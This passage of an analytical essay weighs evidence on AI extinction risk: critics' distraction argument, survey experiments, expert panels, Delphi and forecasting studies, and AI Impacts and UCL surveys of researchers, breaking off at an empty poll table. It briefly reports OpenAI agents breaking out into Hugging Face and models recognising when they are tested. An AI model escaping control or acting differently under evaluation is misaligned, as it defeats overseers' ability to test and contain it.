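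They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" lets companies avoid responsibility by blaming the machine instead of its builders. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

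The journal Nature took a similar line that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop one, and that doomsday talk allows a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also argues for concentrating on the near term, because the unknowns multiply as forecasters look further ahead and nobody can plan sensibly around distant possibilities.

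Critics also argue that warnings serve AI companies' interests. Nature's editors thought that doomsday talk attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun worries that big firms will influence the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) says that journalists and researchers who panicked over the July incident had accepted the industry's own story about how powerful its agents are.

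*Nature and the machines*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, calls the editorial a serious failure of judgement because the editors never considered the consequences of being wrong. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't address whether the warnings draw attention away from other problems. Brauner and Chan come closer to addressing this in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, where they argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. If they are right, the two causes compete less than the critics suppose.

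### An experimental test

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

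The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, those who read them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third. If the critics are right, concern about present harms should have fallen. The table shows how much higher or lower that concern was among those who read the extinction headlines. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no such result.

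| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are increases. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few were bound to look significant by chance, and they corrected for this. Only the first increase, of 0.18, is clearly still significant after the correction.

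The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and its adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The fall did not appear in the larger third experiment. The figures from that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The third experiment wasn't an exact repeat, since participants rated every statement about present harms instead of one chosen at random, but chance is the simplest explanation for the earlier result. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

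This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. However, the participants answered after reading one set of headlines, whereas the critics have years of coverage in mind. The ratings also didn't require trade-offs. Someone can rate extinction and deepfakes eight out of ten each, but a legislative committee with ten days for hearings has to take a day from one to give it to the other, and a foundation has to do the same with its grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

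There is little evidence about officials. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that AI safety was a focus of international conferences in 2023 and 2024, but that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the next summit, in Paris. The warnings evidently didn't hold their attention permanently. Nobody has measured whether officials gave less attention to present harms in the meantime.

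## The case for publishing the disagreement

Experts who can't agree on how dangerous AI is may still agree on how to report what they think. They can settle in advance who takes part, who makes the final decision and what happens to minority views, and then publish the result, whatever it is. Many appeal courts work this way. The majority decides the case, the judges who disagree publish their reasons, and everyone can see how close the decision was. An expert can support such a procedure without knowing whether the result will be alarming.

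### What committees leave out

Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, studied a group of scientists who had to set the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They could aim for a consensus or report accurately how much they disagreed, and concerns about their credibility and authority affected how they weighed the two. Beatty says expert committees often "jointly accept" a position, meaning the members let it stand as the group's view whatever each privately believes.

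Suppose five scientists separately put the safe limit for radiation exposure at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 units, then agree to publish only the figure 10. Readers can't distinguish them from five scientists who each arrived at 10 independently. A mayor deciding whether to build a school near a reactor would want to know that one of the five favoured a limit a fifth as high.

*Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes Beatty on why committees hide their disagreements. Some experts think the public is better off hearing one voice, much as parents settle their differences before they speak to the children. Others fear that if they argue openly, people will doubt whether they know anything. Experts with a good record on public questions can point to it and disagree openly, but those without one may have to play down their differences to be trusted.

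AI experts have no track record of predicting extinction, so by this reasoning they have a strong motive to hide their disagreements. The organisers of the joint statements mostly haven't hidden them. The 22-word statement on extinction gives no probability, rather than presenting a compromise figure as everyone's opinion, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* published comments that contradict one another.

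Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, made a more practical complaint about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. The panel's latest summary for policymakers had projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. According to Grist's extracts from the article, that range left out any rapid loss of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica because the available models couldn't reproduce it. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The summary mentioned that the ice might contribute more, but its range was narrower than the previous assessment's and had a lower upper end, so a harbour planner could easily have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried.

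Oppenheimer and his co-authors found the same pattern in ozone research. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had discounted. In 1985 other scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which the missing reactions turned out to explain. Some scientists had worried about those reactions for years, but the official assessments played down the problem.

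Their account of the climate panel is contested. A letter to the journal, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accuses them of misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus led the panel to understate the risk. If the panel understated the risk because its models were poor, a different procedure would have helped less. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments*, a later study of the ozone and Antarctic cases, supports the more modest claim that the assessors were fairly good at handling doubts about the numbers in their models and much worse at handling doubts about whether the models contained the right processes. That weakness is a problem for a consensus report on extinction from AI, because experts don't agree on which processes belong in the model.

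Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted smaller groups, perhaps competing teams, to write short reports on particular dangers. They thought full assessments that emphasise consensus might be needed no more than once a decade.

### Two panels and their rules

In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that world leaders had asked for at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate the members of an advisory panel, but the panel doesn't write the report. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final say over the wording, under rules drawn up for the first edition and set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

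More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, which makes no policy recommendations. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The advisory panel then commented on a combined draft, as did a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The writers decided which comments to accept. Panel members who still object to the near-final version are entitled to have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A UK government summary still described this option in July 2025, when it was updated during preparation of the 2026 edition.

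The rules also require the writers to state where experts agree, and "where and why" they don't. The reasons for disagreement are the most useful part, because a minister who reads them knows what evidence to watch for. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large falls in wages and employment. They trace many of these disagreements to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people can. They cite papers for both views but don't say how many economists hold each.

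Elsewhere the explanation is thinner. On cyberattacks, the summary says only that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. For AI progress up to 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. On loss of control, it says that current systems are not yet capable of it but are improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It adds that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. LeCun and Hinton could probably both accept most of what it says about loss of control.

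An interim version from May 2024 discussed the reasons in more detail. According to the trade association techUK (2024), it attributed different views of the risk to different expectations about what society will do to reduce it and how well that will work. This is another case of the missing baseline, since an expert's estimate depends partly on her confidence in governments.

The procedure brings in people who would never sign the same statement. Sayash Kapoor, who rejects published probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy, was one of the writers. His co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Hinton and Stuart Russell. Because it includes such a range of people, the report carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them, or even of the chair, so a journalist can quote the extinction statement as Hinton's opinion but not a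 sentence from the report.

A sceptic might also object that the chair, Bengio, has signed several of the warnings and decides on the wording when the panel can't agree. The right to add a footnote offers some protection, but only panel members have it, and readers can easily overlook a footnote.

He also co-chairs the UN's panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI policy, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Fudan University describes the panel's job as turning scattered research into a factual baseline for all countries. The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates and expects them to contribute every year (United Nations, 2026). They serve as individuals, independent of governments and companies.

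The panel released a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel's members think that AI could do a great deal for science, healthcare and education, but that countries won't share the benefits fairly unless governments invest and cooperate. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, they also warn that safeguards can't keep pace with the technology. The report covers much more than existential risk. Bengio and his writers limited their own 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly so that the two reports would complement each other.

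Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissent and a voting rule. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report, but a two-thirds majority could approve it if necessary. When everyone has to agree, one member can block a sentence until the others weaken it, whereas a two-thirds majority can keep the sentence and let the objector write a note. However, the proposal would also let the council change the scientists' wording by the same majority, and its stated purpose is to encourage political support.

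### Three rounds of anonymous answers

Appointed panels mostly describe disagreement in words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tried to measure it with the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers between rounds.

In September 2025 the researchers presented 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons, and each expert rated those they knew about. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and again assuming that they would take practical, affordable precautions. In October and again in November, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, read the anonymous reasons and could revise their own figures. Because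 of the anonymity, a junior researcher could contradict a famous one without either knowing who the other was. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, which include deceiving people, developing weapons and self-proliferation. With precautions, that figure fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

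These numbers are less alarming than they sound because the threshold for a catastrophe was low. In the Delphi study, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (about $12 for every person alive), or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. A cyberattack that cost the world's banks $110 billion and hurt nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament. The Delphi researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

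The experts gave one set of figures for all kinds of harm, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% concerns deaths rather than money. The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. The study is therefore very weak evidence about extinction. Yet MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, puts "18 of 24" at the top and defines "catastrophic" further down. This is much like what Oppenheimer and his co-authors disliked about the climate summaries.

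The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree. They typically expected substantial harm but differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. They largely agreed that users and the general public are the most exposed. The study also separates disputes that better evidence could settle, such as who is exposed to which risk, from disputes about values. For example, more data won't settle whether a company that rents out computing power is to blame for what its customers' AI systems do, because the answer depends largely on one's view of responsibility. Officials can use this distinction without relying on the study's percentages.

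The researchers concede that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Anonymous rounds don't correct for this, because they affect only what people say once they have joined.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 experts who were worried about AI to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

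The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A permanent loss of control without such a collapse would not count. At the start, the median forecast was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried participants. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, but argument explains little of this narrowing. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

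Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which the institute took as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the stalemate.

The participants also looked for what the institute calls cruxes, which are questions that would be settled soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

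A made-up sceptic from the institute's notes helps to explain why the effect is so small. She puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. The event is informative by her standards, since it would more than triple her estimate, but her new estimate would still be far below 20%.

The sceptics generally wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a demonstration of a sort, though it didn't test whether a model could copy itself or resist shutdown, and experts drew conflicting lessons from it.

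The groups were much closer on some questions than on others.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI beats people at the mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
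| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Both groups expect very capable AI this century, but they differ by four centuries over when it will take charge. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out when a more intelligent species arrived on their continent.

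The agreement in the last row is weaker than it looks. The institute lengthened the period and also widened the list of harms beyond extinction to include a halving of the population or a collapse in people's reported well-being. A thousand-year forecast can't be checked in the participants' lifetimes, and many of them stressed that they had little confidence in such predictions. We also can't tell from the figures how common either view is, because each side had only 11 people, chosen because they disagreed.

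Some of the sceptics' comments are more surprising than the numbers. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. These comments give advocates of joint statements strong support, because they come from people who reject the high estimates and still think the danger is serious enough to act on. The institute learned this only because it recorded the disagreement in detail.

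### Slow reports and busy readers

Critics of this approach can point out that few people have time to read long reports. The extinction statement has 22 words, while the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has about 150 pages before the references. The long reports also date quickly. Bengio's report used evidence published before December 2025, and the UN panel released its report on 1 July 2026. Neither could cover the July break-out, which OpenAI disclosed later that month. Employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* a week after the disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report* has issued short updates between editions to keep up, including one on risk management in November 2025.

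There is little evidence about who uses the reports. In January 2025 Britain's then technology secretary sent the first full edition to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology (Kyle, 2025). The UK government said the findings would inform the following month's summit in Paris, where, according to Brookings, policymakers moved away from existential risk. The UN arranged for governments to hear its panel's findings in Geneva in July 2026. So the reports reach the right people, but a covering letter and a presentation can't show that anyone read beyond the summary or made a different decision as a result.

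A report may not need many readers if the right person passes on its message. At the launch of the UN panel's report, the Secretary-General told governments "Do not wait" and said "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). He reduced 59 pages of preliminary findings to something close to a joint statement, which is effective but leaves out whatever the panel wrote about its doubts.

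Climate science offers the best evidence that long reports can change policy. Oppenheimer and his co-authors credit the climate panel's first assessment with helping to start negotiations on the UN climate convention, and its second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol. But both times governments were responding to a conclusion the scientists had reached together. The four authors called for more attention to uncertainty only in 2007, once the general credibility of climate science was secure. A supporter of joint statements could fairly reply that AI is where climate science was in 1990, and that governments first need to hear whatever the experts agree on.

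## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Finding out what AI researchers agree on requires asking those who haven't signed a letter or joined a panel. AI Impacts, a research group, has done this four times. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and both times the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In 2022 it also asked about extinction more directly, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

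### The 2023 survey

For the third round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences and in one journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. In a small trial, researchers were much more likely to reply when offered $50, so the team offered everyone $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

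Nearly all respondents saw two questions that mentioned extinction. Early on, they were asked to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

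| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five that add up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

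On the first question, 38% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. On the other three, between 41% and 51% did.

The last row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, but a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 answers showed the same pattern. Perhaps people find a disaster more believable when they read how it would happen.

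The first row is odd in the opposite way, because its question assumes that machines already surpass human workers, which should make a terrible outcome more likely, yet it produced the lowest mean. Respondents had to divide 100 points among good and bad outcomes, which may have lowered their answers for the bad one. These framing effects can roughly double the mean. They are far too small to turn 5% into one in a million, though Grace and colleagues didn't try the format with sample odds of rare events.

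Respondents gave a single probability for extinction or disempowerment, so the median for extinction alone could be well below 5%. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction, and that newspapers can mislead readers by shortening the result to a "risk of extinction".

About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would do exactly what its makers asked for, which might not be what they wanted. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, while 14% said it was not a real problem or not an important one. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

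The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one, and 27% the current one. In addition, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers issuing a joint statement in 2023 could therefore have claimed to speak for most of the field if they supported safety research, but not if they supported a slowdown.

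### A higher median in the fourth round

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, 1,489 researchers answered the question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10% and their mean was 18%. These figures come from press reports, not AI Impacts' own paper, and it is unclear from the reports which version of the question they refer to.

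The median doubled in little more than a year, but that need not reflect a dramatic change of mind. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023 at least 41% of respondents had already given 10% or more on each version of the extinction question, so fewer than one in ten had to raise their answer for the median to double. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by less than two points from 16.2% in 2023. Researchers may have become slightly more worried, or the one in ten who replied this time may have been more worried to begin with. The wording may matter too, since one version of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023.

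The spread of answers is at least as informative as the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses what appears to be the same survey, in which a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that in this case "the field can't agree on anything".

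Hanania is right that researchers disagree about the size of the risk. A government that believed the researchers who said 1% would plan, or at least spend, very differently from one that believed those who said 25%. But on his figures about three-quarters of the researchers gave an answer of 1% or more, which looks like wide agreement that the danger isn't negligible. That may overstate the agreement, because AI Impacts suspects that many people who write 0% or 1% mean a tiny fraction of a percent. The answers of 5% and above are harder to discount, and at least half the researchers gave 10% or more.

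### A different question, a different impression

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and got results that seem to contradict this. They asked "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, which didn't make the top ten, and 1.4% of respondents said that nothing about AI worried them.

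Karanam's survey doesn't support her subtitle, which answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not". A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, at some unknown date, can honestly say that she worries most about the fake videos she saw this morning. Similarly, a woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that her house will burn down while she owns it may well say that she worries most about its leaking roof. A fire would be far worse, but the leak is certain and she has to deal with it this week.

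The AI Impacts survey shows that one group of people can hold both attitudes. In 2023, 86% of those who rated a list of AI scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. No other scenario scored higher. These respondents came from the same sample that put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or 10%.

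The UCL team's categories also lower the figure for existential risk. Fears that people won't be able to control AI went under "alignment and control" (4.0%), and fears that humans will lose their power to act went under "disempowerment" (1.0%). AI Impacts' question covers both if the loss is severe and permanent. Together with existential risk, these categories make up at most 8.4% of the answers. The true total is probably a little lower, because the team put some answers in more than one category (the percentages in the full table add up to about 137). A fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would probably count as malicious use. Karanam says few respondents described a specific misuse, so it is impossible to tell how many had a catastrophe in mind.

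Even 8.4% is a small minority, which matters for the argument over joint statements. AI Impacts asked its respondents to estimate the chance of extinction, but very few researchers name extinction as their main worry unprompted. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement claimed both that the danger is real and that it should be a priority. AI Impacts' figures support the claim that most researchers who replied think the danger is real. The UCL figures suggest that if the organisers had asked the field to choose one danger to warn the public about, it would probably have chosen a different one.

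### The researchers who didn't reply

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part. The fullest defence is on AI Impacts' blog, by Katja Grace herself, who has an interest in the surveys' reputation. She points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, so a low response rate is a poor reason to prefer its result, and that the UCL team seems to have discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. That doesn't show that AI Impacts' own 15% is enough. In a review of 199 surveys that Grace cites, the median response rate was 26%, though about 10% seems to be normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

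She has three main arguments, and each covers a different stage at which unworried people might have dropped out.

The first concerns how recipients decided whether to open the survey. The invitation described its subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, well known for its warnings about AI. The response rate was 8–9% whichever logos she used. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

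A second possible source of bias is people who saw the questions and didn't answer them. About 15% of those who looked at the questionnaire left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that even if everyone who gave up or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median estimate would still be 5%.

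Her third argument is the best reply to the charge that campaigners inflated the result. She looked only at respondents who had discussed the social impact of machines smarter than people a few times at most, or couldn't remember thinking about it at all. Their median was also 5%. People who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire out of fear of it.

However, this argument creates another difficulty, because if researchers who can't remember thinking about the subject give the same 5% as everyone else, the number may have little to do with their expertise. A surgeon who has never considered the safety of the hospital's lifts could also put the chance of a serious accident at 5%, but that wouldn't be a medical opinion. Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot had a median of 9%. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether thinking about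 it raised these researchers' estimates or whether people who were already worried thought about it more.

The size of this difference is also uncertain. In one table in their preprint, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the next table, both groups have a median of 5% on the same question. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median can't be 5%, so at least one table must be wrong.

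None of the three arguments covers researchers who recognise the survey and refuse to take part because they consider the subject nonsense. Grace knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about a tenth of those who don't reply. She thinks this is probably too high and that the effect would be small anyway. A rough calculation also points to a small effect. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If a tenth of those who didn't reply would all have answered below 5%, and the rest were like the respondents, the figure for everyone would be about 53% and the median would stay at 5%.

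It wouldn't take a much bigger difference to lower the median, though, because nonrespondents outnumber respondents by more than five to one. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have answered 5% or more, then most researchers overall would be below 5%. That would require a gap of nine points between respondents and nonrespondents, which is quite possible, so the exact median is uncertain. The broader finding that more than a few AI researchers take the risk seriously is much more secure, because it would be wrong only if nonrespondents almost unanimously dismissed the risk.

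Grace and colleagues checked for non-response bias by looking up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Most of these gaps seem harmless. Industry and academia had the same median, and respondents who had studied in Asia had a higher one (10%), so having too few of them would, if anything, lower the overall result. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 59% of highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, close to the 57.8% for the whole sample. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their field. But these checks can't show whether people's views about extinction affected whether they replied, because two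 professors with the same employer and citation count can have opposite views.

### Criticism from outside

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the 2023 survey on different grounds, linking it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Critics of the movement say it distracts people from present harms.

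Open Philanthropy funded the survey and also paid for the eight-week debate between sceptics and worried experts. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder. She adds that much of the survey's funding goes to respondents, to attract people who would otherwise ignore the invitation. She says it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

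Readers have good reason to scrutinise a survey whose organisers and funders belong to one side of a debate, but that connection alone doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. The organisers also don't seem to publish only alarming results. They reported that the average estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and that most respondents were optimists. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since published the study by Grace and colleagues, so reviewers could examine the method, but they can't know what the 85% who didn't respond think. Grace suggests a better test, offering some researchers far more than $50 to see whether the estimates fall as more reluctant people take part. Ideally, someone unconnected with AI Impacts would run it.

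### October 2026

The large surveys all took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Cybernews, a commercial news site, has since polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers that hadn't been peer reviewed. The poll ran online from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results in detail.

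When asked about self-improving AI, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% found it not plausible at all. Cybernews didn't ask for a probability of extinction, so these answers don't show whether researchers' estimates have risen since December 2024. More respondents expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run (48.5%) than a bad one (29.1%).

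Among respondents, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to pause it, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% preferred slower progress.

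Opinion may well have shifted, since the poll came less than a month after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace. But the 55% who wanted to slow down or pause were about 56 people in a sample of roughly 100. Even if the sample were random, which is unlikely for a small online poll, the margin of error would be about plus or minus ten points. The questions also differed, because AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general and Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems. A researcher might want to restrain those systems while hoping for faster progress in medical imaging.

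Cybernews also asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years. Misuse by people again came first (37.9%), followed by structural effects such as concentrated power and weakened institutions (28.2%) and misalignment (20.4%). In the UCL survey, only 4.0% of answers had raised alignment and control. Some researchers may have changed their minds after the summer's incidents, but it's also much easier to pick misalignment from a short list than to think of it unprompted.

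Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews are weak evidence about the views of the companies' staff as a whole. According to Smartmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. The median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was also 10%, but that question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

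## What the public says when polled

Officials deciding whether to act on the experts' warnings will also want to know what voters think. Acting is easier to defend politically if most people already fear that AI could end humanity. But if people express that fear only when a pollster raises the subject, they may stop supporting regulation once they feel its drawbacks.

### The polls of autumn 2026

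At least five pollsters questioned Americans about AI in September 2026. A researcher at Anthropic had just resigned with a warning about human extinction, and on 12 September the company's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down together. Public First, a London firm, began polling for Politico the next day, and the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the results of a YouGov survey that began on 16 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* carries a Reuters report on an Ipsos poll, and Boston 25 News carries the Associated Press's account of its poll with NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In Russia, the polling company Russian Field and the website Naked Science ran a survey in early November, according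 to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026).

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question (shortened) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
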